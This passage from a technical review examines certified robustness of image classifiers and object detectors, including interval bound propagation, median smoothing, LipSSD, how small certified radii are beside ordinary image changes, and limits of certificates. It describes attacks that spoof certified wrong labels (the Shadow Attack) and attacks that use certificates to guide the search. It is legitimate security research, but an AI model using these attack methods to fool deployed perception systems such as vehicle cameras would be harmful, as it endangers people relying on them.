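Interval bound propagation can give a range for each number that describes a box. The certifier must then calculate the lowest possible IoU of any box within those ranges, and the result depends heavily on the method it uses.

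Suppose that, on the original image, the predicted box perfectly fits the object that is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. Perturbations within the ball can move the box's centre by up to 5 pixels horizontally and vertically, and can change its width and height by up to 10 pixels each. Each edge can therefore move by up to 10 pixels.

- **Bounding each operation separately.** The shared area is at least 80 × 30 = 2,400 pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 120 × 70 = 8,400. The combined area is then at most 8,400 + 5,000 − 2,400 = 11,000, which gives an IoU of at least 0.22. This is far too low, because no box is the smallest and the largest at once.
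- **Checking whole boxes.** Each of the four edges has a lowest and a highest position, which makes 16 extreme boxes. The worst is the smallest, with an IoU of 2,400/5,000 = 0.48.
- **Keeping the ranges for centre and size.** The 80 × 30 box cannot actually occur, since the width never falls below 90 or the height below 40. The worst possible box is 90 × 40, with an IoU of 3,600/5,000 = 0.72.

With a threshold of 0.5, only the last calculation yields a certificate. Brückner and colleagues use this approach because SSD and the YOLO versions they study describe each box by its centre and size, as adjustments to a preset "anchor" box. They prove that the lowest and highest IoU occur among 169 candidate boxes, formed by combining 13 options for the left and right edges with 13 for the top and bottom. A program can check all of them quickly. The ranges themselves may still be too wide, but branch-and-bound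 can narrow them.

### Certified runway and YOLO detectors

Few object detectors have certificates that cover every image in a ball. Nirala and Sarkar built one such detector, for runways, in 2025. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a modified YOLOv2 trained and certified with interval bound propagation. Its inputs are 128 × 128 pixel crops from LARD, a public collection of runway images for landing approaches, and its certificates use the L∞ norm. They cover only the crop, so finding the runway in the full camera image would need a separate guarantee.

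The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark based on YOLOv2. To make proofs feasible, its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used colour images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The network still outputs 845 boxes, five for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. A tool must prove that at least one box keeps detecting the same object, with confidence above a preset threshold, under every allowed change to the image. Kaulen and colleagues do not state how large those changes are.

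Of the 72 test cases, α,β-CROWN proved 61, NeuralSAT 52 and PyRAT 40. NNV recorded 71, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its count may not be comparable. No tool reported a counterexample. The property is fairly weak, since it concerns the network's raw output. Duplicate removal could still delete the box around the object, and the network may detect any number of objects that aren't there.

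Brückner and colleagues report the first formal verification of realistic versions of YOLOv3 and SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector. Their tests include runway detection, and in one counterexample a change to the image reduced the IoU of a predicted runway box from 0.89 to 0.11. They tested 50 images from each dataset because a proof can take minutes per image. They also replaced the layers that pick the largest of several neighbouring values with layers that average them, which are easier to analyse, so their guarantees apply to the modified networks.

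### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing to object detectors. The method treats the whole detector, including duplicate removal, as a single function and runs it on many noisy copies of an image. It then takes the median of the predicted box coordinates rather than the average, because a few extreme predictions affect the median much less.

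1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to each. Clean every copy with a noise-removal network, then run the detector on it.
2. Match up the boxes from different copies. The detector lists boxes in no fixed order, so the program groups them by class and by region of the image, then sorts each group by position. If a copy has too few boxes, it fills the gaps with infinite values.
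3. For each coordinate of each box, sort the 2,000 values and output the median.
4. Read off a lower and an upper limit from the same sorted list. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of at most ε, the new median lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the original list.
5. Form the 16 extreme boxes from these limits. Certify the detection if the lowest IoU with the true box is above 0.5 and the class label is the same at both limits.

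Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The share of noisy copies in which a box's left edge falls below some value is like a classifier's vote share, and a change of size ε can at worst reduce it from 92.5% to 50%. To allow for sampling error, the program uses wider limits, roughly the 100th and 1,900th of the 2,000 sorted values. If the detector misses the object in more than about 100 copies, the upper limit is infinite and the box gets no certificate.

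The usual score for detectors is average precision (AP). It combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. For certified AP, Chiang and colleagues count only certified boxes as correct and divide their number by the largest number of boxes that the detector could output under attack, so the score falls if an attack could make the detector report objects that aren't there. They tested three detectors on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

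| Detector | AP without smoothing | AP with smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing removes about a third or more of each detector's AP, and very little of the rest can be certified. Chiang and colleagues describe the certified scores as far below what real applications need. Loose bounds may be part of the reason. When they attacked their best smoothed detector within the certified radius, its recall fell by only 1.1%, although a stronger attack might have lowered it further. Without the noise-removal network, certified AP for YOLOv3 falls to 0.44%. Smoothing also requires running the detector 2,000 times on each image.

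### Position estimates within a tolerance

Median smoothing works for any numerical output, including a position. Suppose a network's estimates of an aircraft's distance from the centre line form a bell curve over the noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. With ε/σ = 1.44, an attacker can move the median by at most 1.44 × 0.2, or about 0.29 metres. The tolerance has to cover this movement as well as the network's ordinary error. If the median on the original image is already 0.3 metres from the true value, the total error could reach 0.59 metres and exceed a tolerance of half a metre.

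Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, suggests two ways to choose a tolerance. A carmaker can agree on one with its supplier, or engineers can base it on how precisely people label the images. When Cheng marked the centre of a lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks often differed by 10 pixels, so it would make little sense to demand greater accuracy than this from the network.

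Cheng then trained networks to find the lane centre in greyscale images of 320 × 128 pixels. The training method computes interval bounds starting from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. The resulting guarantee covers any image that produces nearly the same values at that layer as a training image. Starting there keeps the calculation small however many layers come before, but it gives no pixel-norm radius, because a small change to the pixels can cause a large change at a late layer. The guarantee holds for the whole training set only if the training error reaches zero, and Cheng notes that it never came close. In tests with a simple attack, the extra training made some of the six networks clearly harder to fool and hardly changed others.

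A certificate for a landing system might guarantee that it locates each runway corner to within two pixels, but the same pixel error causes a larger error in the aircraft's estimated position when the aircraft is farther from the runway. Engineers would have to convert the pixel tolerance into a bound on position error at every distance where they want a guarantee.

### LipSSD and robustness under attack

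A single run of a classifier with a bounded Lipschitz constant yields a certificate, which makes the same approach attractive for detectors. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues published LipSSD, a version of SSD that limits how much most layers can magnify a change in their input. They left the layers that compute the final box coordinates unrestricted because it is still unclear how well restricted networks can predict such numbers. LipSSD therefore has no certificate, and they claim none, but they did measure how well it withstands attacks.

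The table gives AP averaged over the object classes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. One attack is designed to displace the boxes and the other to make objects disappear. KITTI contains road scenes photographed from a car, and Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs.

| Images and L2 size of attack | Detector | Unaltered images | Displacement attack | Disappearance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
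| KITTI, 1.0 | LipSSD | 76.8% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1% | 1.6% | 16.0% |
| LARD, 1.0 | LipSSD | 94.8% | 20.3% | 47.7% |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | LipSSD | 56.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |

On road scenes, LipSSD keeps most of its accuracy under attack and loses only three points on unaltered images. On runways, it is much better than the ordinary detector but still fragile. Its score on the LARD runway images fell to 20.3% under an attack with an L2 radius of 1, so no sound certifier could give it a higher certified score on those images at that radius. A similar version of another detector, FCOS, reached 37.4% under the same attack but scored 88.8% on unaltered images, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary FCOS.

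The choice of specification also matters in practice. On LARD, LipSSD scored more than twice as high against the attack that tried to make runways disappear as it did against the attack that displaced the boxes.

### The gap to full-size detectors

Image size is the clearest difference between detectors with full proofs and those in ordinary use. A colour image in the competition's YOLO benchmark has 8,112 input values, and a 128 × 128 runway crop has 49,152. A standard 640 × 640 YOLO input has about 1.2 million. LipSSD uses 1,024 × 1,024 images (3.1 million values) for roads and runways because distant objects would be too small at a lower resolution.

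Memory is one obstacle to working at that scale. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes for a full-size YOLO network. The graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. The competition also included a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million input values. The two tools with results on it found counterexamples to six properties and proved none.

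Median smoothing can handle full-size detectors, but it takes too much computation for most vehicles. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the detector would have to run 60,000 times a second. Formal proofs that take minutes per image are also too slow. LipSSD runs as fast as an ordinary SSD, though training takes about twice as long. A certificate built on such a network might be fast enough to compute in operation, but Lébé and colleagues know of no Lipschitz certificate for object detection.

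YOLOv3 dates from 2018. Brückner and colleagues note that newer versions contain attention layers or predict boxes without anchors, both of which remain very difficult for current verifiers. Lébé and colleagues excluded transformer-based detectors because of their attention layers.

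## How small the certified changes are beside real ones

The certificates described so far have radii such as 36/255 in L2 or 8/255 in L∞. Most everyday changes to an image, such as a slightly brighter scene or a shift of one pixel, have pixel norms far larger than these radii.

### Radii in grey levels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by c, the L2 size of the change is c × √150,528, or about 388c. Dividing an L2 radius by 388 therefore gives the largest change it allows to every value at once.

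In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 127/255, or about 0.498. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of one grey level (1/255), which is too small for an 8-bit image to record. Changing k values by one grey level each gives an L2 size of √k/255, so an 8-bit image within the radius can differ from the original by one grey level in at most 127² = 16,129 values. Larger changes must be limited to fewer values.

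| L2 radius | Equal change to every value | Most values that can move by one grey level |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.09 grey levels | 1,296 (0.9%) |
| 127/255 | 0.33 grey levels | 16,129 (11%) |
| 1 | 0.66 grey levels | 65,025 (43%) |
| 3 | 1.97 grey levels | all |

Newer results do not cover much larger changes. In 2026, Hu and colleagues reported ImageNet scores for radii of 36/255 and 1. At a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of the images.

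The same L2 radius, spread evenly over an image, also changes each colour value less when the image is larger. On the 1,024 × 1,024 images that LipSSD uses, a radius of 127/255 comes to about 0.07 grey levels per value. Cohen and colleagues argue, however, that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under stronger noise, so smoothing can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius.

An L∞ radius of 8/255 allows larger changes, since every value can move by up to eight grey levels at once. The L2 size of such a change can reach 12.2, about 24 times 127/255. The best score at that radius in the earlier comparison was for CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels.

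### The size of ordinary changes

The next table applies the same arithmetic to four changes that a person would hardly notice or would easily see past.

| Change to a 224 × 224 image | L2 size | Multiple of 127/255 | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value brighter by 0.03 | 11.6 | 23 | 7.7/255 |
| Every value brighter by 0.05 | 19.4 | 39 | 12.8/255 |
| A 20 × 20 pixel patch changed by 0.5 | 17.3 | 35 | 127.5/255 |
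| Sensor noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 3.9 | 8 | about 12/255 |

The patch covers 0.8% of the image and changes 1,200 values by 0.5 each, so its L2 size is 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3. An L2 ball of radius 127/255 allows a change of 0.5 in about one value, which is one colour channel of one pixel.

Only the smaller brightness change fits inside an L∞ ball of radius 8/255. The noisy image falls just outside because about 250 of its 150,528 values change by more than eight grey levels, and a single change that large would be enough to put it outside.

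Camera noise alone can put a frame outside the certified ball around the previous one. Suppose a car is parked, nothing in view moves, and each frame has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two successive frames then differ by about √2 × 3.9 = 5.5 in L2, which is 11 times the ball's radius.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

Networks often tolerate noise of this size, even though it lies outside the ball, because very little of random noise points towards the boundary between two labels. If that boundary is flat and lies 0.5 from the image, an attacker can cross it with an L2 change of just over 0.5 by moving the image straight towards it. Random noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions, and its component along any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. With σ = 0.01, the noise has a total L2 size of 3.9 but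 typically moves the image only about 0.01 along the direction of the boundary, so crossing it would take a deviation 50 times the standard deviation.

Randomized smoothing depends on classifiers tolerating random noise much larger than the smallest successful attack. For their certificates at a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25, which has an L2 size of about 97 on a 224 × 224 color image. That is almost 200 times the radius, but this noise crosses a flat boundary 0.5 away only 2.3% of the time. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, tolerate random noise larger than the smallest successful attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of input values. The image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388.

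Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a limit on the chance that noise finds an attack. Let the flat boundary lie at distance ε from an image with n values, and draw the noise evenly from an L2 ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. Then

probability of a different label ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a 224 × 224 image and noise up to ten times the size of the attack, the limit is below 10⁻³²⁸.

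The researchers also tested real networks. Small attacks fooled ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 94.2% of the images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to ten times as large as the attack that had worked on it. For 97.5% of these images, none of the random changes altered the network's label.

The results for traffic signs were less clear. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of sign classes apart in images of 30 by 30 pixels. Random changes up to five times the size of the attack fooled the networks on 5.1% of the vulnerable test images, and changes up to ten times the size fooled them on 36%. The formula gives about 0.1% for the latter. Either the real boundaries are not flat, or the team missed smaller attacks. Either way, the protection that comes from having many pixels was much weaker on these small images.

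Sutton and colleagues conclude that sampling noise is an inefficient way to detect or certify against attacks, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with n. That holds when the noise is a fixed multiple of the attack's size. Smoothing avoids the problem by using far larger noise. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, the noise is 194 times the attack's size. The formula's limit is then about 7%, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure a vote.

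Nearly all noisy copies of an image lie outside its certified ball, so a certificate does not prove that the network tolerates sensor noise. Engineers have to test for noise tolerance separately, which is easy because they can generate as much noise as they like.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

Cullen and colleagues give a rule for how much protection a certificate in one norm offers against an attacker whose changes are limited in another. If the certificate has radius r in the norm Lp, and each image has d values, it rules out every attack up to an Lq size of

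r × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

Some changes beyond that size lie outside the certified ball. For an L2 certificate and an attacker limited in L∞, 1/q is 0 and 1/p is ½, so the factor is 1/√d. This matches the calculation above for equal changes because the two balls first touch where every value changes by the same amount. On a 224 × 224 image, an L2 certificate at 127/255 covers every L∞ change only up to 0.33/255.

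Converting an L∞ certificate to L2 uses a factor of 1, so a certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of 8/255, or 0.031. The conversion loses much of the original guarantee, which also covers some changes with an L2 size of 12.2. Converting the result back to L∞ would leave a radius of only 0.02/255.

Cullen and colleagues warn that a certificate can give a false sense of security when its norm differs from the attacker's. They add that current radii are often too small to rule out attacks that people cannot see.

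### Changes that people barely notice

Gilmer and colleagues call pixel norms a poor proxy for what humans see. They reproduce a set of images that are all equally far from an original in L2 but look very different from one another. They also note that, for most images, a shift of one pixel is subtle to a person but large in any Lp norm.

Shifting an image by one pixel can change it by far more than the certified radius. If the left half of a 224 × 224 image is black and the right half is white, a one-pixel sideways shift switches one column of 224 pixels from one colour to the other. Each pixel has three colour values, so 672 values change by 1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The L2 size of this change is √672, or about 26, which is 52 times the certified radius of 127/255. Its L∞ size is 1, the largest possible. Edges in a real photograph are softer, so each changes the pixel values less, but there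 are many more of them.

Vehicles routinely produce such shifts. If a camera's view spans 60 degrees across 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 0.27 degrees. At 30 frames a second, a car turning 8 degrees a second shifts the image by about one pixel per frame.

Shifts of this size do cause some errors. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed one-pixel change altered the output of networks of that time in 30% of cases. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, instead imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224 × 224 cropping window one pixel across a larger photograph, so that one column of the scene left the window and a new one entered on the opposite side.

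The most accurate network Shifman and Weiss tested was DINOv2, a large model trained on a vast collection of unlabelled images. A random one-pixel shift changed its label 2.4% of the time, and the worst one-pixel shift an attacker could choose for each photograph changed the label for 6.6% of them. The network's internal description of the image was less stable than its label. When Shifman and Weiss used that description to find the most similar picture in a set of 1,300 from the same class, the worst shift changed the result for about 38% of the photographs. Other systems often use such internal descriptions, so a shift that leaves the label unchanged may still affect them.

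Shifman and Weiss also reduced these errors without retraining the network. Their program scores every crop of the image by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. A shifted image usually still contains that crop, so the network receives the same input as before. With this cropping step, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 1.3% of the photographs, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. A system can thus become more stable under a change with a large pixel norm, even if that change lies far outside any certified ball around the image.

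Nearby video frames differ by a mix of small shifts, noise, blur and slight movement. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames before and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds on either side. Human reviewers discarded neighbours that showed significant movement, blur or a change of background. The researchers then scored each network on the worst of the remaining frames from each video.

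On the worst of about twenty similar frames, the median accuracy of 45 classifiers was 16 percentage points lower than on the original frames in one collection and 10 points lower in the other. The best network in the first collection fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. An object detector's average precision fell from 62.8% to 48.8%, and both its boxes and its labels became less accurate. The share of wrong frames is smaller than these drops suggest, because one wrong frame in a set of about twenty counts as a failure. The networks also date from 2019. Even so, the test shows that frames that look alike to a person can receive different labels with no attacker involved.

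### Distances between classes

One way to judge the size of a radius is to compare it with the distance to the nearest image whose correct label is different. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 might include all the other images in a collection, or none of them.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

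| Images | Usual radius in attack experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures leave out a few bad examples. In SVHN, for instance, the researchers removed three of the 73,257 training images because one picture appears twice with different labels and another is mostly noise. *OCCAM* (2024) found similarly few conflicts in Tiny ImageNet, with four duplicates under different labels among 40,000 images.

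As with the MNIST distances mentioned earlier, if the balls do not overlap, a classifier can label all of them correctly. Yang and colleagues construct one by giving each input the label of the nearest class. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, any point within r of an image is at most r from the correct class and at least r from any other, so the label holds. The proof assumes that the classes are separated, but the measurements cover only a sample of images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and yet lie closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. Copying the label of the nearest training image would then give the wrong answer.

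The same measurements limit how much larger the balls can become. For the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, balls with an L∞ radius above 0.106, or 27/255, overlap. No classifier can then be correct throughout both, because it would have to give the shared images two labels. A brightness change of 0.05 is below that limit, but changing a patch by 0.5 exceeds it, as does shifting a sharp black and white edge by one pixel, which has an L∞ size of 1. Most pairs of images are farther apart, so individual images could have larger certificates, but a single L∞ radius large enough to cover the patch change or the shift would be too large for the dataset as a whole.

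### A measure that depends on direction

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues propose Projected Displacement, a measure of a change's threat that depends on the change's direction as well as its size. It estimates how far the change moves an image towards images of other classes. They call a change safe if the image's old label is still correct and unsafe otherwise.

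1. Choose 50 representative training images from every other class.
2. For each of them, measure how far the change moves x along the straight line towards it. Movement at right angles to the line counts for nothing, and movement away from it counts as zero.
3. Divide the result by half the L2 distance from x to that training image.
4. Take the largest value over all the chosen images.

A score of 1 means that the change has moved x halfway towards an image of another class. If the nearest such image is 100 away, a change of 40 straight towards it scores 0.8. A change of the same size scores 0 if it is at right angles to every line from x to an image of another class.

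In one example, Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Stronger colour saturation scored 0.38 on the measure, Gaussian noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, and a person would still label all three images a rose hip. The fourth change, which turned the photograph into an image of another class, scored 3.16. The four scores are in a sensible order, although the blurred image scored above 1.

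They then applied 30 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and compression, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Many of the corruptions had an L∞ size as large as the difference between two images of different classes, so any L∞ limit that admitted them would also admit a change of class. A limit on Projected Displacement could admit most of them and still exclude a change of class. The exceptions included weather effects and digital changes such as altered contrast at full strength, which had a high Projected Displacement because they remove most of the information in the image. A driving system has to handle heavy fog, so a low-threat set defined this way would leave out some of the cases that matter most.

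Muthukumar and colleagues used the new measure to test networks under attack, not to certify them. At an L∞ radius of 16/255, the most robust classifier kept 25% accuracy, or 32% when the threat score was also limited. They generated each attack for the L∞ ball first and then adjusted it to the new limit, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack. Computing the measure also requires the image's correct label, to determine which classes count as "other", and a vehicle in operation does not have that label.

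### Where the ball sits in the camera pipeline

All these distances apply to the numbers that enter the network. A chain of hardware and software turns the scene into those numbers, and *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes this chain for autonomous vehicles.

1. Light passes through the lens and a pattern of colour filters. Each element of the sensor records only one colour.
2. The sensor chip converts the readings into numbers and corrects defective pixels. Automotive sensors often merge several exposures so that bright and dark areas are both visible.
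3. An image signal processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring elements and reduces the number of brightness steps. It may then correct colour and tone, remove noise, crop or resize the image, and compress it.
4. The network receives the result. Other software uses the same images to adjust the exposure and gain for later frames.

A certified ball is centred on the image the network receives, after the camera has processed it. A small change in the scene can become a large change in that image. For example, a bright headlamp in one corner of the view may cause exposure control to darken everything else. Darkening a uniform mid-grey 224 × 224 colour image by 5% changes each value by 0.025. The L2 size of that change is 9.7, almost 20 times the certified radius of 127/255.

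The chain can also shrink a change. If the processor reduces an 896 × 896 image to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. The noise's L2 size drops from 15.5 to about 1, still roughly twice the radius. Where sunlight has already pushed part of the sensor to its maximum reading, brighter sunlight does not change that reading.

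A radius at the network's input does not correspond to any fixed change in the scene. Converting between them would require a model of the camera and its settings, which some proofs that start from brightness or blur partly include. The same problem affects attacks that begin before the network's input, such as the one Kühr and colleagues describe, which injects false image data into the connection between the camera and the processor. That data still goes through colour reconstruction, tone correction and resizing, so a limit on the attacker's changes in the cable is not the same limit at the network's input.

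## Why a stable prediction can be a wrong one

A classifier that labels every image "road" is perfectly robust. No change to an image can alter its output, so a sound certifier would certify every image at every radius in any norm. The classifier is also useless, because it gives pedestrians, lorries and stop signs the same label. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) used a constant classifier to show that a robust model is not necessarily good.

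Cullen and colleagues describe how a stable prediction can be wrong under randomized smoothing. Suppose a classifier ignores the image and gives one fixed label with probability 0.75. With pA = 0.75 for that label and pB = 0.25 for the runner-up, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.67σ, or 0.34 for σ = 0.5. On traffic signs from 43 equally common classes, that label would be correct for about 2.3% of images.

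Verified robust accuracy exposes a classifier with stable but wrong predictions on test images, but a vehicle in operation has no correct labels to check against. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes that a single counterexample within the radius falsifies a certified claim. The counterexample must be an image that the classifier labels differently, so the claim is still true if every image within the radius gets the same wrong label.

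Ordinary smoothed classifiers also make stable errors. With 100 noisy copies per image, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues labelled 65% of the test images correctly, labelled 23% incorrectly and abstained on the other 12%, so about a quarter of the labels it gave were wrong. These errors were not sampling accidents, since a vote over 100,000 copies gave the same labels. Under the smoothing theorem, each wrong label has a positive radius, though some radii may be tiny.

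### Theorem 1 and "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues state in Theorem 1 of their 2025 position paper that a certificate of size ε may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence does not reveal whether the input has been attacked. If the input is itself an adversarial example, the nearest image with a different label may be one that the network classifies correctly. The certified radius is therefore not always a distance within which no adversarial example exists, though researchers often describe it that way.

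The theorem needs little proof, and Cullen and colleagues concede that the constant classifier may seem an obvious example. Their larger claim is that the word "guarantee" can mislead people. They argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, because an operator who believes that a certified model is safe from attack may see no need for other protection.

In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers, who learn from the radius where not to search. Their attack, which uses this information, found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the input by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

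Researchers who warn that robustness certificates can become "security theater" answer two objections. The first is that any improvement in security is worth having, even if it is incomplete. They agree, but expect the language of guarantees to make users neglect other defences. The second is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who understand their limits. The researchers reply that less technical decision-makers will come to rely on certificates as the tools spread. Both replies are predictions about behaviour, and the studies of user expectations cited in support concern data privacy, not certified networks. The theorem behind a certificate is certain, but the warning, though plausible, has not yet been tested on the operators of such systems. A carmaker could avoid relying too heavily on certificates by using them only as evidence of stability and measuring accuracy separately.

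### When an adversarial example can have a certificate

Mangal and colleagues appear to contradict this. They consider a network that gives a label only when a certifier proves local robustness at radius ε, and abstains otherwise. Their Theorem 5.4 states that an input that receives a label is not an adversarial example. The theorem assumes that the attacker's changes never exceed ε in the certified norm, and the proof is short:

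1. The attacker starts from an original image x₀ and produces an altered image x, at a distance of at most ε.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x₀ lies in the ball of radius ε around x.
3. The certificate for x proves that every image in this ball gets the same label as x.
4. The network therefore gives x₀ and x the same label, and the attack has changed nothing.

If the attacker changes the image by more than ε, the second step fails. With an L2 radius of 0.5, the theorem covers a change of size 0.4. After a change of size 20, the original lies far outside the ball around the altered image, and the certificate covers only images within 0.5 of the altered one.

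Mangal and colleagues prove that the altered image gets the same label as the original. If the network mislabeled the original, it gives the altered image the same wrong label. The certified label is correct only if the original label was correct and the altered image still shows the same thing.

| Attacker's change | Label of the original | Certified label of the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| At most ε in the certified norm | Correct | Correct, if the image still shows the same thing |
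| At most ε in the certified norm | Wrong | The same as the original's label |
| Larger than ε | Correct or wrong | Correct or wrong |

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematical guarantee that a prediction stays constant against an attacker limited to the certified norm and radius, but they note that the prediction may still be wrong. The two groups disagree about which attackers to expect and how people will interpret a certificate. On a road, the limit on the attacker is hard to justify. Somebody who sticks tape on a sign has no reason to keep the change below an L2 norm of 0.5, and even a small patch can far exceed that.

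### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack that makes a network assign a wrong label and issue a certificate for it. Their Shadow Attack allows changes with a large pixel norm and uses three penalties to keep them inconspicuous. The penalties favour changes that vary smoothly across the image, leave the average colours nearly the same, and brighten or darken red, green and blue together.

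The attack on smoothed classifiers ran for 300 steps. It adjusted the change to the image so that more of 400 noisy copies got the chosen wrong label, which also enlarges the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result, but tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to limit computation. The version that could alter the three colours separately succeeded on every image for which the classifier had not abstained. In one case, the classifier certified the label "hook" for an image of a black swan.

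| Images | Noise σ | Mean radius, unaltered images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

A small radius does not reliably identify an attacked image. Cullen and colleagues call using radius to detect attacks a heuristic without theoretical backing, and on CIFAR-10 it fails at every noise level. On ImageNet, the spoofed radii are about 38% smaller at the two higher noise levels, so requiring a minimum radius would filter out some attacks there, along with many unaltered images. Trying more target classes might have produced larger spoofed radii.

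Certificates from bound propagation were also vulnerable. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained at an L∞ radius of 8/255 with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear relaxation. The networks gave a correct, certified label on about 28% of unaltered images and a wrong, certified label on about 33% of attacked images.

These certificates are all valid, because the attack changes the image into one for which the wrong label is stable under small pixel changes. The attack requires knowledge of the network's internals and direct control over the pixel values, so the experiment does not show that someone at the roadside could do the same to a passing car.

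### Changes inside the ball that alter the true label

An attacker who stays inside the ball can still make a certified label wrong by changing what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this fault excessive invariance, meaning that the network keeps its label when the correct label has changed. They studied MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which researchers had trained networks to be robust in large balls. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, a black background pixel can become a visible grey and a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6, so an attacker can draw one faint line and weaken another.

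A program took a digit, searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble that image within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same radius. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

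Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under every change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but the people's label only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its output matched the people's label 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the 87% figure is based on the assumption that the original label stays correct throughout the ball.

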